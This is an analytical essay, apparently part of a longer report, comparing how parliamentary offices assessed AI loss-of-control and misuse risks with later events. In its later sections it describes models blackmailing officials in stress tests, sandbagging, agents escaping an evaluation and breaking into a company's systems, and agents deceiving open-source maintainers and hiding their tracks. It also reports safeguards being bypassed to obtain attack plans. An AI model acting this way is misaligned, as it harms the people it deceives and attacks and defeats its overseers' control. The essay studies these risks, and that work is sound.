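Bentley's third law is that intelligence needs exhaustive testing. A system that tells objects apart by ten colours can distinguish ten kinds. Adding ten shades gives 100 combinations, and 100 such features give 10¹⁰⁰. Bentley argued that the amount of testing could grow exponentially as machines became more intelligent, and that this would slow progress however fast computers became. Bentley also thought that even a superintelligent machine would have no reason to hurt people, because people would shape AI to suit themselves, as they had shaped cats and dogs.

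The first law is less reassuring than it sounds, because companies have strong reasons to supply the pressure. The theorem in the second law covers all possible problems, most of which nobody will ever want to solve, so it doesn't rule out a machine that beats people at the problems they care about. Bentley observed that the human brain uses many specialised structures, but a machine could contain many too.

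Bentley's third law slows down only developers who test thoroughly before release. OTA had also said that nobody could fully test a very complex system, and had concluded that such a system might fail disastrously. Bentley saw much the same difficulty but concluded that such systems would arrive slowly. Both conclusions could be true, but a company in a hurry might skip the tests, and the difficulty of testing would then be a reason for fear.

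Bentley gave sounder practical advice, which was that lawmakers should work on safety tests and certification for each application, such as driverless cars, and should retest systems that keep learning after approval. Bentley worried that alarm about science fiction could lead to deaths by distracting people from this work.

Miles Brundage, a policy researcher at Oxford, argued in an essay for "conditional optimism" about AI. He thought that if people could overcome the technical, ethical and political difficulties, AI might do enormous good by speeding up useful work, helping people and institutions coordinate, and freeing people from jobs they did not want. He noted that some experts thought extreme harm was likely and that the risks could include human extinction, but he did not try to estimate what would happen. He opposed the view that AI was too dangerous to develop at all.

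Most people could accept this position because it depends so heavily on its conditions. Nordmann had complained about authors who slide from a hypothetical technology to its consequences, which hopeful authors can do as easily as fearful ones. Brundage avoided this by keeping the conditions in view, but those conditions are the difficult part for a legislature.

Olle Häggström, a statistician at Chalmers University in Sweden, gave the most direct warning. In Boucher and Lawrie's summary, he argued that the chances of very bad effects might be small and poorly understood, but the effects would be so grave that people had to take them seriously. He added that people entering unknown territory may be making fundamental mistakes.

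Ord and colleagues had reasoned in the same way, and the argument applies to Bentley's essay, which cited a book by Häggström as an example of the fear that AI might "get loose". A legislator might think that Bentley is 95% likely to be right, and that if he is wrong there is a 1% chance of catastrophe. The overall risk would then be at least 1 in 2,000, which is far too high to ignore if the catastrophe is human extinction.

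Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, rejected the terms optimism and pessimism and wanted to discuss rational risk management instead. He proposed international cooperation and a global code of ethics, partly because a ban in one place might drive controversial research to countries with lower ethical standards. His main example was artificial consciousness, a danger quite different from loss of control because the victims could include the machines themselves. He also provided a list of policy options, which members could debate even if they could not decide between Bentley and Häggström.

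### What STOA made of the disagreement

Giménez Barbat took a side in her foreword to the collection. She wrote that legislators must resist the temptation to legislate about problems that do not exist, and blamed the fear of superintelligence on an ancient human tendency to pessimism. She repeated Bentley's view that AI consists of mathematical algorithms that look for patterns, and that robots wanting to rule the world were pure science fiction. She mentioned Häggström only for an estimate of how much AI would add to the economy, and did not say that one of the four authors thought the danger deserved serious attention.

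The introduction is more careful. In it, Philip Boucher, the STOA official who managed the project, wrote that nobody could predict how AI would develop, and that a rational position would lie between unrestrained optimism and paralysing fear. STOA had left the contributors free to make their cases as they liked. In a post announcing the collection, *New collection asks if we should fear artificial intelligence*, Boucher (2018) explained that experts from different disciplines struggle to find a common language, which makes their disagreements hard to resolve.

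Publishing opposed essays let each author make the best case for their view and let readers examine Bentley's reasons for themselves. It also suits an office that must not appear to favour anyone. But the views of four authors cannot show how opinion is divided among researchers in general, and the format gives a well-supported claim the same standing as a weak one.

STOA could have gone further without taking a side, by asking Bentley and Häggström to reply to each other and to name an observation that would change their minds. Bentley had written that no existing AI could use one method to process speech, drive a car, play a complex video game and plan a company's investments. If he had agreed that a machine with several of these abilities would count against his second law, the Parliament would have had a specific development to watch for. Boucher was right that people from different disciplines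 often misunderstand each other, but that is a reason for the office to help explain their arguments to one another.

### "Centuries from now"

A year later STOA published its own briefing, *Why artificial intelligence matters*, in which an official, Boucher (2019), divided the subject into current and speculative challenges. He pointed out that people use the term AI both for tools that help detect cancer and for self-replicating robots that might have extreme effects on humanity "centuries from now". He called the robots "a speculated and unlikely future" and asked people to specify the methods, timeframes and probabilities they had in mind when making arguments about AI.

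This was a reasonable request, but Boucher did not meet it himself. He gave no source for "centuries" and no probability. The collection he had managed the year before cited a survey in which AI researchers gave an even chance of machines outperforming people at every task within 45 years. Bentley had mentioned the survey only to dismiss it, but readers could at least check its estimate. Boucher's time horizon also applied to robots that copy themselves, which are harder to achieve than a program that escapes control. It now looks far too long as a guide to extreme risks from AI in general.

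Boucher described two versions of the danger. In one, an advanced AI develops goals of its own, expects people to switch it off and hides its abilities until it is too powerful to stop. In the other, it keeps a harmless-sounding goal, such as making paperclips, but pursues it so effectively that it enslaves humanity or turns all the matter on Earth into paperclips. Both would require "immense paradigm shifts" in how AI worked, rather than ordinary improvements.

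Boucher was just as sceptical about the promised benefits. He argued that existing AI was as far from the systems that were supposed to make everyone healthier and richer as it was from a runaway machine, so people who dismissed the runaway machine as a scare story should regard those promises as marketing. Paschen and colleagues had noticed the same thing about nanotechnology in 2003. Boucher also accepted Häggström's main point, writing that some possible effects were so serious that even a very small chance of them should "demand at least some reflection".

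The most useful part of the briefing connects the remote danger to an existing one. In 2009, Air France flight 447 crashed, killing 228 people, after its automated controls malfunctioned and the pilots, who had relied on them heavily, could not take over smoothly. Boucher thought that people might similarly come to trust AI over their own judgement and lose the practice they would need in an emergency. If large parts of society depended on such systems, people might find it difficult to overrule them. This risk does not depend on machines having goals of their own, and a legislature could begin addressing it immediately, for example by requiring operators to practise working without the system.

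Boucher did not make that suggestion or attach any policy options to the speculative challenges. He came closest in a short passage on "red lines" that AI should perhaps never cross, which included artificial consciousness capable of suffering and weapons that kill without human approval. He warned that bans on these would be hard to enforce because developers could work in secret or move abroad.

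Autonomous weapons show how unstable Boucher's two categories were. He discussed them under speculative challenges even though he wrote that they were "certainly within the capabilities of today's AI" and had described, earlier in the same briefing, a drone already in service that finds and destroys radar systems without human supervision. A member who used the headings to decide what was urgent could have put off a question that was already before the Parliament. Boucher also did not say what would move a runaway AI out of the speculative category, although his own description suggests an obvious sign, an AI system that hides what it can do from the people testing it.

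## What the offices have written about artificial intelligence since 2023

Britain hosted a summit on the dangers of the most advanced AI a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The 28 countries that signed the summit's Bletchley declaration warned of substantial risks from deliberate misuse and from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The House of Lords Library later quoted this passage for members. Boucher had classed loss of control as a speculative challenge only four years earlier, but the offices and libraries now had to explain it to legislators whose governments called it urgent.

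### One item in a list

Six weeks after the summit, POST published a long briefing, *Artificial intelligence* (Gajjar, 2023), which explained how machine learning works, what had driven its recent progress and what people worried about. The chapter on concerns has nine parts, which range from false answers to the treatment of workers in Kenya who filtered toxic content for ChatGPT. None covers loss of control or weapons that could kill large numbers of people. Elsewhere, Gajjar reported a fear that freely available frontier models might help malicious people attack national infrastructure.

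Gajjar included "potential existential risks" in a bulleted list of harms, between the spread of false information and data security. A footnote uses a Cambridge research centre's definition of existential risk as human extinction or the collapse of civilisation. Gajjar did not explain how AI might cause either.

Gajjar used the phrase once more, in a passage on models so complex that nobody can tell how they arrive at an output. The passage lists existential risk among the concerns this raises, along with fairness and liability. But the example is of a person harmed by an AI system's decision who can't find out what went wrong or who is liable, a real problem that has little to do with extinction. Gajjar could have made the connection in one more sentence, by adding that people who can't see how a model makes decisions may not notice that it is pursuing the wrong goal.

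Superintelligence gets fewer than 100 words at the end, in a chapter called "Perceptions of AI" that is otherwise about public opinion. Experts disagreed about whether, how and when anyone could build it. Microsoft had described some new language models as having more general intelligence than earlier ones, but others disputed this, and some experts thought existing AI could not learn abstract concepts. Gajjar gave no dates or probabilities. OTA's box on molecular machines reported a range of dates, though it was not much better at explaining why experts disagreed. Gajjar also noted that computing power might not keep growing at the same rate after 2030 because of cost and a shortage of chips, but did not connect this to when superintelligence might arrive.

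Gajjar's technical explainer left most policy questions to a POSTnote due in 2024, so readers would not expect it to discuss extinction at length. It mentions the summit, the declaration and the new AI Safety Institute, but a member who read it would not have learned what the 28 governments were worried about.

### A briefing on loss of control

Two years later, in an annual speech on threats, the head of MI5, Sir Ken McCallum, mentioned AI systems that might evade human control. He said he was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios" but that it would be "reckless to ignore" the potential for harm. Lord Fairfax, a Conservative peer, put down a question about it, and the House of Lords Library wrote a briefing for the debate on 8 January 2026. The briefing takes about 15 minutes to read and is entirely about loss of control.

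It follows the International AI Safety Report, an expert review that 30 countries commissioned, in describing two ways of losing control of AI. One is passive loss of control, in which people stop supervising AI properly. This may happen because its decisions are too fast or too complicated to follow, because people trust it too much, or because competition pushes organisations to automate more than they can oversee. The crash of Air France flight 447, which Boucher used as an example in 2019, was a small case of passive loss of control.

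In active loss of control, the AI system itself undermines the people in charge. Somebody might build it to do so, either to cause harm or to protect it from interference. It might also happen by accident. If developers specify a goal badly, the system pursues something they did not intend, and it may avoid supervision because doing so helps. The Library's 2026 briefing for peers mentioned "sandbagging" as one method, in which a system hides its true abilities by doing worse on tests than it could. Boucher had also described an AI that hides its abilities, but as part of a story that would need immense changes in how AI worked, whereas the briefing treated the possibility as an ordinary item.

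As evidence, the Library cited a 2025 study by Lynch and colleagues, who gave AI models harmless business goals in a fictional company. Under stress testing, some models blackmailed officials, leaked sensitive information and disobeyed commands. This is stronger evidence than an argument from first principles because it shows that a harmless goal can lead to harmful behaviour in an existing model. But the researchers designed the scenario to pressure the models, so the result is a poor guide to how often models would behave this way in a real office.

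### How likely, and according to whom

The Library told peers that experts agreed existing AI could not undermine human control. It added that some systems had begun to show "rudimentary versions" of the abilities needed to do so, and that the government's testing institute had found some of these abilities were improving. It called the likelihood of active loss of control "uncertain" and said experts disagreed about when, if ever, it would become a significant risk.

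Calling the risk "uncertain" is accurate but gives a peer very little information, because the word is compatible with both one in three and one in a billion. OTA's phrase about missile defence software, "large enough to take seriously", at least committed it to the view that the risk deserved attention.

The Library could have said more without taking sides, because it had already identified two of the things that experts were unsure about. One was how quickly the abilities would improve, and the other was whether AI systems would use them. Adding the chance that people fail to stop the system gives a chain much like the one OTA drew up for recombinant DNA:

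P(active loss of control) = P(ability) × P(use, given ability) × P(people fail to stop it, given use)

Suppose one expert puts these three probabilities at 50%, 10% and 50%, which multiply to a 2.5% chance of disaster. Another might agree about the first but put the others at 1% and 10%, which gives 0.05%. The first expert thinks a disaster is 50 times as likely, even though they agree about how capable AI will become. They disagree about how AI systems would behave and how good the safeguards are, and a committee could ask witnesses about both. These numbers are invented, but an office could ask real experts for their estimates.

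Passive loss of control needs a separate risk calculation because it could happen even if AI systems never schemed or tried to escape.

### Proposals from outside

For possible action, the Library listed what four organisations wanted:

- The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, wanted a law with compulsory testing before release, a duty on developers to report, and powers for regulators to intervene.
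- ControlAI, a campaign group that more than 100 parliamentarians support, wanted a ban on developing superintelligence.
- RAND, which the government had commissioned, wanted an agreed definition of loss of control, criteria for detecting it, and plans for escalation and containment.
- The Centre for AI Safety, an American non-profit, wanted to keep autonomous AI out of critical infrastructure, to make cloud companies liable for escaped AI running on their machines, and to set up an off switch that countries would agree on together.

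These are much more specific than anything in Gajjar's explainer or Boucher's briefing. RAND's detection criteria would be especially useful, since people can't respond to an event until they agree how to recognise it. Existing government guidance told regulators that it was "vital to be able to intervene" in an AI system whatever its level of autonomy. That is sensible, but it assumes an ability that loss of control would take away.

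However, the Library set out the proposals without their drawbacks, which OTA would have included. The liability rule has the same weakness as lawsuits against genetic engineering companies, since a very large disaster would cost more than the firm could pay. An enemy might try to use an off switch that is shared by several governments. All four organisations wanted more precautions, and the Library listed no proposal from anyone who thought the existing ones were enough. The briefing cites an article by sceptics in its notes, so the Library knew of them.

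### After the summer of 2026

The House of Commons Library published *AI safety*, an introduction to the subject, in October 2026. Rough (2026) told members that AI could help malicious people develop bioweapons, such as an engineered virus, and that the filters companies use to block harmful content can fail. Rough also described the debate on whether superintelligence is possible and whether anyone could control it. Some people argue that it could threaten humanity's existence if it did not share human values. The summary gives no likelihood for either danger and says that people disagree about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them.

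Unlike earlier writers, Rough also had an incident to report, in which AI agents running on an OpenAI model escaped the environment meant to contain them during an internal evaluation and went online. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a machine learning company, and tried to hide what they had done. It was one of several incidents that summer in which agents went beyond what their operators intended. The British government responded by announcing a team to deal with such incidents.

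Oddly, Rough's summary puts these incidents in the section on governance, as background to the government's response. The earlier section on risks discusses loss of control in terms of superintelligence, which it calls hypothetical. A member who reads only that section could conclude that loss of control is a concern only for AI that nobody has built, though the agents that broke into Hugging Face were not superintelligent. The incident may not be a loss of control in the full sense, but it is clearly relevant and belonged in the same paragraph as the discussion of control.

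Rough also explained a disagreement about what safety means. Technical work mostly aims to make a model reliable and obedient before release, while some argue that safety depends on where and how people use it. The two approaches broadly match the two kinds of loss of control. Better testing may catch a model that schemes, but it won't help an organisation whose staff have stopped checking what their model does.

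### American auditors look for misuse

GAO's recent documents cover what people might do with AI more than what AI might do by itself. Its September 2025 *Science & Tech Spotlight* on AI agents opens with policymakers' concerns about misuse, lost jobs and "unintended consequences", a term that could mean anything from a deleted file to a catastrophe. Its December 2025 *Science & Tech Spotlight* on malicious use lists advice on building weapons among the harmful things AI can produce, and warns that no generative AI system is immune to misuse. It gives no estimate of likelihood and ends with three questions, including what actions could reduce the risks to federal agencies and businesses. These questions are less helpful than OTA's policy options because readers have to think of both the answers and the objections to them.

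GAO published much stronger evidence on 18 November 2026. *Artificial Intelligence* describes covert tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok that GAO staff ran that spring. All four systems produced feasible attack plans in under 12 hours, even though their safeguards had reacted to the requests. Two of the plans were designed to cause mass casualties and two to cause economic harm. GAO used research, surveillance and interviews with experts to check that the plans were viable.

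POST or a parliamentary library would normally have reported what other people thought about the safeguards, whereas GAO, mainly an auditor, tested them. The result is also easy for a legislator to understand, but it doesn't show how many people would attempt such a plan or how many of them would succeed.

Four successes in four attempts is a small sample. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate could be as low as 47%, at the usual 95% confidence level. This uncertainty matters less because an attacker can keep trying. At 47% per attempt, at least one of three attempts would succeed about 85% of the time.

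GAO acknowledged that the information was not new, but the systems assembled it in hours rather than weeks or months. The best way to measure that advantage is to give the same task to people who have only a search engine, as in the studies TAB cited in its 2026 report. GAO's result is compatible with the laboratory trial in that report, in which AI gave beginners no advantage, because GAO tested planning and the trial tested practical work. The attacks GAO studied were also of a familiar kind, which could kill many people but far fewer than a pandemic could.

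The Congressional Research Service has mostly dealt with law and the executive branch. The summary of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), as reproduced in the blog post *From CRS* (2026), stated that no federal law gave anyone broad powers to regulate AI. It also observed that the Biden administration's focus on AI safety "appears to be shifting toward security concerns" under President Trump. Britain made a similar change in 2025, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The new wording could affect which risks people look for, because security work usually starts with an enemy, and an AI system can go wrong without one if its goal is badly specified.

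Other American work follows the same pattern. The Congressional Research Service has a short briefing, *Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks*, and its list of publications, *Artificial Intelligence*, includes papers on algorithmic discrimination and federal criminal law. In May 2026 GAO began a full technology assessment of AI in cyberattacks and cyberdefence. According to EPTA's *Artificial Intelligence For Cybersecurity*, GAO will examine how AI has changed what attackers can do, how it helps defenders, and which policy options might help.

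GAO also published a framework that month for assessing how well the United States competes in AI. Analysts choose the outcomes that matter, find indicators for them, analyse the data and develop policy options. The same method could be applied to other subjects. An analyst could choose "people can reliably shut down deployed AI agents" as the outcome, and the indicators could be the number of escapes from test environments or the share of agents that a company can halt within a minute. Congress could then follow the risk from year to year even if nobody could estimate its probability.

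### Limits that parliaments might set

The Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), an international organisation of national parliaments, goes further than any of the offices. Its web page *Artificial intelligence* lists "potential extinction-level events" among the risks of AI and calls them particularly alarming. In 2026 the IPU published a brief on how parliaments can deal with extreme risks and organised a 90-minute online event on the same subject with three UN bodies and the Commonwealth Parliamentary Association.

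The IPU's announcement, *Extreme risks from AI*, lists four concerns: cyberattacks, including risks to the command of nuclear weapons; help for non-experts in making biological and chemical weapons; manipulation on a scale that could undermine democracy; and loss of control over highly autonomous systems. It refers to a call for "red lines", launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, which asks governments for a binding agreement on what nobody may build or use AI to do. The speakers included Lori Trahan, a US representative who co-sponsors a bill on oversight of advanced AI, and Brando Benifei, who steered the EU's AI Act through the European Parliament.

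The IPU argued that elected representatives have to set the limit of acceptable risk, because this is a judgement about what a society will accept. OTA made much the same argument about recombinant DNA in 1981, but did not say where the limit should be. The IPU, by contrast, began its event from the view that some uses and abilities of AI are too dangerous to permit under any circumstances, and asked what parliaments should do about them. An organisation that works for parliaments collectively can probably take such a position more easily than an office that has to keep the trust of every party in a single parliament.

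An absolute ban makes most sense for irreversible harms, a description that fits some of the four areas better than others. Lawmakers could fairly easily forbid AI from launching nuclear weapons, because that is a specific use. A ban on large-scale manipulation would have to distinguish it from advertising and election campaigns. A ban on an ability, such as helping a non-expert make a pathogen, requires a test of whether a model has that ability, and a model could pass the test by sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. Any treaty with such limits would therefore need inspectors with a technical means of detecting sandbagging, which legislation alone cannot provide.

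### The documents compared

| Source | Loss of control | Mass-casualty misuse | Space | Likelihood, and from whom | Action offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gajjar, for POST, December 2023 | "Existential risks", with no mechanism | No | A list item, a footnote, a passing mention and under 100 words on future AI | None; experts differ | None |
| House of Lords Library, for a debate in January 2026 | Yes, by several routes | Only where people build an AI to do harm | The whole briefing | "Uncertain", mainly from the International AI Safety Report | Proposals from four outside bodies |
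| TAB, July 2026 | Outside its subject | Yes, biological weapons | The whole report | Improbable that novices could make a pandemic virus; TAB's own judgement | Screening of DNA orders, controlled access to models, an "if-then" strategy |
| Rough, for the Commons Library, October 2026 | Yes, mainly through superintelligence | Yes, an engineered virus | About a paragraph on each in the summary | None | Reports talks on slower development and global standards |
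| GAO, September 2025 to November 2026 | "Unintended consequences" of agents | Yes | A full report on covert tests | Plans feasible, from its own tests | Open policy questions |
| IPU, 2026 | Yes | Yes, biological and chemical weapons | The whole event | None | Binding international limits |

The British documents have come to describe the danger in more detail. In 2023 it was a two-word label with a footnote. By early 2026 peers could read about several routes to loss of control and an experiment bearing on one of them, and by October the Commons Library had reported an actual escape. The descriptions probably grew because models became more capable, which left much more to describe than in 2023.

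They are only part of the explanation. The three British documents come from three different bodies, and the Lords Library wrote about loss of control because a peer had asked about it. TAB wrote about biological weapons because the Bundestag's defence committee was worried about them. EPTA's members chose AI and democracy for their 2024 joint report, a theme that leads more naturally to elections and disinformation than to loss of control. Comparing old and new editions of the same briefing would be a better test of whether an office has changed its mind, but POST does not normally revise its briefings, so Gajjar's explainer still describes the concerns of 2023.

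The offices have improved least at estimating likelihood. TAB gave its own judgement, in words rather than numbers, for one group of possible attackers. The others mostly reported that experts disagree, which was already the case when STOA published its four essays in 2018. Even a rough range of estimates, attributed by name, would help a member decide whether ControlAI's proposed ban is a reasonable precaution or an overreaction.

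The offices also differ in what they can check. Anyone can open a chatbot account, so GAO could test for misuse without asking permission. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were in a company's internal evaluation. An office would need the company's consent or a legal right of access to examine such a model before an accident. France's OPECST can demand documents and inspect state bodies without warning, but private companies build frontier AI.

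## How their risk judgements compare with later events

OTA published its view of engineered microbes 45 years ago and its box on molecular machines 35 years ago. STOA published its briefing on AI seven years ago. Later events let us check parts of all three, though much less than one might expect.

### Forty-five years without an epidemic

In 1981 OTA thought an accidental catastrophe from recombinant DNA highly unlikely. Since then nobody has traced an epidemic to an engineered microbe, although laboratories all over the world now routinely work with recombinant DNA. The one disputed candidate is the virus that causes Covid-19, whose origin remains unsettled. Some suspect that it escaped from a laboratory, and fewer think that researchers had altered it.

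A National Academy of Sciences committee that revisited the question a few years later also agreed with OTA. It concluded that engineered organisms were fundamentally no different from conventionally bred ones and "not inherently dangerous", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Genetically Engineered Organisms Not Dangerous, Science Panel Finds*. The committee still wanted some test microbes that might threaten the environment to carry a "suicide gene" that would destroy them afterwards.

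It is tempting to treat the clean record as proof that OTA was right, but it proves very little. Suppose the chance of such an epidemic is the same every year, p, and each year is independent of the others. The chance of 45 years without one is then (1 − p)⁴⁵. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p that would make so clean a record only 5% likely:

(1 − p)⁴⁵ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/45, or about 7% a year

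The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3, and the same shortcut works for any long run of n years without an event. (The exact answer here is 6.4%.) Risks well below the bound would nearly all have left the same record:

| Annual risk | Chance of 45 years without an epidemic |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1% |
| 7% | 4% |
| 1% | 64% |
| 0.1% | 96% |
| 0.01% | 99.6% |

A risk of 1% a year would be alarming, since it would make an epidemic more likely than not within 70 years. Yet even at that risk, the chance of a record like ours would be almost two in three. Someone who thought in 1981 that 1% and 0.01% were equally plausible should now put about 61% on the lower figure, up only slightly from 50%. Lowering the bound to 1% would take 300 years without such an epidemic, and lowering it to 0.01% would take 30,000. If Covid-19 turned out to count, the bound would rise only to about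 10%.

The calculation also wrongly assumes constant exposure. Far fewer people worked with recombinant DNA in 1981 than do now, so the early years are weak evidence about the present risk.

A lack of recorded harm is also informative only if someone was monitoring for harm. OTA found that little was known about the health of workers in the fermentation and vaccine industries, whose representatives called the matter a "non-problem" that had never merited monitoring. The NIH guidelines let each institution decide whether to monitor its staff. Eli Lilly required employees to report every illness, and at Abbott Laboratories a physician checked on any recombinant DNA worker who was away for more than a day, but other companies were free to keep no records. People would surely notice a large epidemic, but they might not notice a few unusual infections in a factory, near misses that would help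 in estimating the chance of something worse. OTA recognized the general problem, writing that the lack of demonstrable harm "does not mean that damage cannot occur".

OTA's judgement about accidents still looks sound because of the evidence it had in 1981. Researchers had tested several of the steps that would lead to an accident, and the reassuring results would have justified a low estimate of the risk even if very bad luck had later caused one.

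### Deliberate attacks and the skill they need

OTA was luckier about deliberate misuse. It assumed that the countries that had signed the Biological Weapons Convention had done so in good faith. But the Soviet Union, one of the treaty's three depositary governments, was running a large secret weapons programme at the time, as President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. A 1979 anthrax outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk had already led the US government to question Soviet compliance before OTA published. No engineered epidemic followed, but this doesn't show that OTA judged the risk well, because its assumption was false and the world escaped for some other reason.

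OTA's other reassurance was that terrorists would need considerable scientific sophistication to make anything worse than the microbes they could already get. This judgement remained sound for a long time. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, and it tried to use biological weapons in the early 1990s. It is not known to have killed anyone with them, and it turned to nerve gas.

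AI has now weakened that protection, although by how much is uncertain. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reported that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices trying to develop biological weapons. That does not establish that the models could provide such help, but in 1981 nobody had to run such a test because no machine could have given a novice such advice.

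The evidence from 2026 is mixed. AI did well in the written tests that TAB described and in GAO's covert tests of attack planning, but gave beginners no advantage in the laboratory trial. In November the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) concluded that more capable AI lowers the barriers to high-risk activities in general. The group behind it came largely from Chinese companies and universities, with some foreign experts. The paper also listed misuse among the AI risks that have already caused substantial harm, though this referred to misuse and crime broadly, not to biological weapons.

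The knowledge barrier is now lower, but the practical skill barrier still held for beginners when researchers last measured it on a large scale. That measurement is already dated, and it did not cover people with partial training, whom OTA should have worried about most. No attack has refuted OTA's claim about terrorists, but a legislature could no longer rely on it without requesting new tests each time the models improve.

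### The missing protoassembler

The forecasts that the Office of Technology Assessment collected in 1991 are easier to check because they came with dates. The earliest prediction for a protoassembler was 5 to 10 years, a period that ended in 2001. Proponents expected molecular machine technology more broadly within 10 to 30 years, or by 2021 at the latest. Nobody is known to have built anything like the programmable factory they had in mind. In 1995, a year before the earliest predicted date, *The Potential of Nanotechnology for Molecular Manufacturing* (Nelson and Shipbaugh, 1995) reported that scientists and policymakers alike disagreed about whether the technology was viable in the foreseeable future.

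Chemists can now build molecules that rotate, move along a track or carry a load, and three chemists won the 2016 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for their work on such molecular machines. In 2017 a team at the University of Manchester reported a molecular machine that could be set to make any of four versions of a product. Other researchers have made DNA structures that copy themselves, but only from strands prepared in advance and under cycles of heat and ultraviolet light.

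Whether this meets OTA's review trigger depends on how one reads the trigger. OTA's definition, a molecular machine that can make others, literally describes part of every living cell, and the self-copying DNA structures come fairly close to meeting it. But OTA meant a basic component of a new manufacturing technology, and by that reading the trigger has not been met. The DNA structures could not spread in a field because nobody there would supply the strands or switch on the lamp. OTA left no test for borderline cases, so a committee that had kept watch since 1991 would have had to decide this for itself. A reasonable test would be whether the machine can make others from ordinary raw materials without outside control.

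OTA advised that regulation would be premature, and this has held up because there are still no assemblers to regulate. The proponents were wrong about timing, but the missed dates settle whether they were also wrong about the probability that anyone will ever build an assembler only if people were seriously trying. Drexler complained in a later foreword to *Engines of Creation* that the multi-billion-dollar programme the United States launched in 2001 only seemed from a distance to be pursuing his vision. If that is right, the missed dates are weak evidence that assemblers are impossible. OTA had warned that unpredictable economic and social factors influence a technology's development, whatever science can establish about its feasibility. Still, a proponent can blame a lack of funding indefinitely. A forecast that depends on a large research programme should state that condition, so that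 readers can later tell whether the forecast failed or its condition was never met.

### What has become of "centuries from now"

In a 2019 briefing for STOA, Boucher called self-replicating robots with extreme effects on humanity unlikely and placed them "centuries from now". He also thought that for an AI to escape human control would take immense paradigm shifts, not just ordinary improvements.

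The last of these claims has held up worst. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave AI agents a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models, and in 10 runs an agent went beyond the task and acted against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

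In the worst case, the agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. One agent left public messages with instructions for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them.

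AISI had made some of this easier by deliberately allowing internet access and switching off the developers' misuse filters, so no agent had to break out of anything. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that the challenge had no legitimate solution, but agents also misbehaved when the instructions were correct. A human reviewer rejected the malicious code, and AISI stopped everything within about an hour of discovering the problem. It found no resulting real-world harm.

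Believing that the test was pretend would be a poor excuse for the model's behaviour, though nobody can be certain what it took to be real in July. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined this in simulated repeats of the test. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar but less marked results.

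This is recognisably a small-scale version of Boucher's story of a machine that pursues a harmless-sounding goal too well. Nobody told the agent to deceive anyone, and as far as AISI could tell, it did so only to finish its task. Bengio and colleagues attribute recent progress to larger models, more training after the first stage, and more computing power for each answer. None of these was an obvious revolution, and although one could call some of this progress a paradigm shift, "immense" would be an exaggeration.

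The claim about time is harder to assess because seven years can't refute a prediction about the 23rd century. It was also strictly about robots that copy themselves, which nobody has built. However, well-informed people have changed their expectations of how soon AI will outperform human experts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in November that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed things down. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

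Their main evidence was an estimate by METR, a non-profit evaluator, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR also thought that AI itself might account for about 80% of the increase. A forecast built on one rough estimate for one company could easily be wrong. But even if such systems took ten times as long to arrive as they expect, that would still be only a decade or two. "Centuries" is no longer a defensible estimate of how long AI might take to become powerful enough to be extremely dangerous.

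Boucher's remaining claim, that extreme effects on humanity were unlikely, has not been tested. No AI system has caused a catastrophe, but seven years without one are compatible with an annual risk of up to about 35%, and even that bound assumes that AI in 2019 was as dangerous as it is today. The July incident does not test the claim either, because it showed an agent willing to deceive people but did not show that people were unable to stop it. The World Internet Conference group concluded that the conditions that could trigger catastrophic risks from AI are still not well enough understood, and the evidence probably does not support a stronger conclusion.

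### Forecasts that keep moving

The AI Futures Project has been wrong about timing in both directions. Its scenario *AI 2027* described AI rapidly taking over AI research in 2027. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace they had predicted, an estimate they later revised to 75%. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had hardly changed and that they were somewhat more confident in them.

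The November revision came less than three months after that. Even the most aggressive version of the August model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress as much as METR's estimate implied. Such an unlikely outcome is fairly strong evidence against the model, and Lifland and colleagues treated it that way, though they could not determine what had gone wrong.

Any one of these dates would have been outdated within months of an office publishing it, and a sceptic could fairly ask why a legislature should listen to the next one. But the people revising the dates disagreed by a few years about when such AI would arrive, not about whether it would. De Ganay and Gillot assured the French parliament in 2017 that superintelligence was no risk in the short to medium term, and their claim avoids this problem only because it gave no date.

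A predicted date that is too late can also do more harm than one that is too early, because lawmakers may miss years in which they might have prepared. Drexler's date was too early, but taking it seriously would have meant only a feasibility study and perhaps a few hearings for Congress. OTA's milestone remained usable after the proponents' dates had passed, whereas a member of the European Parliament who relied on Boucher's "centuries" would have had no reason to look at the question again before July 2026.

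## Whether the reports shaped law in the United States

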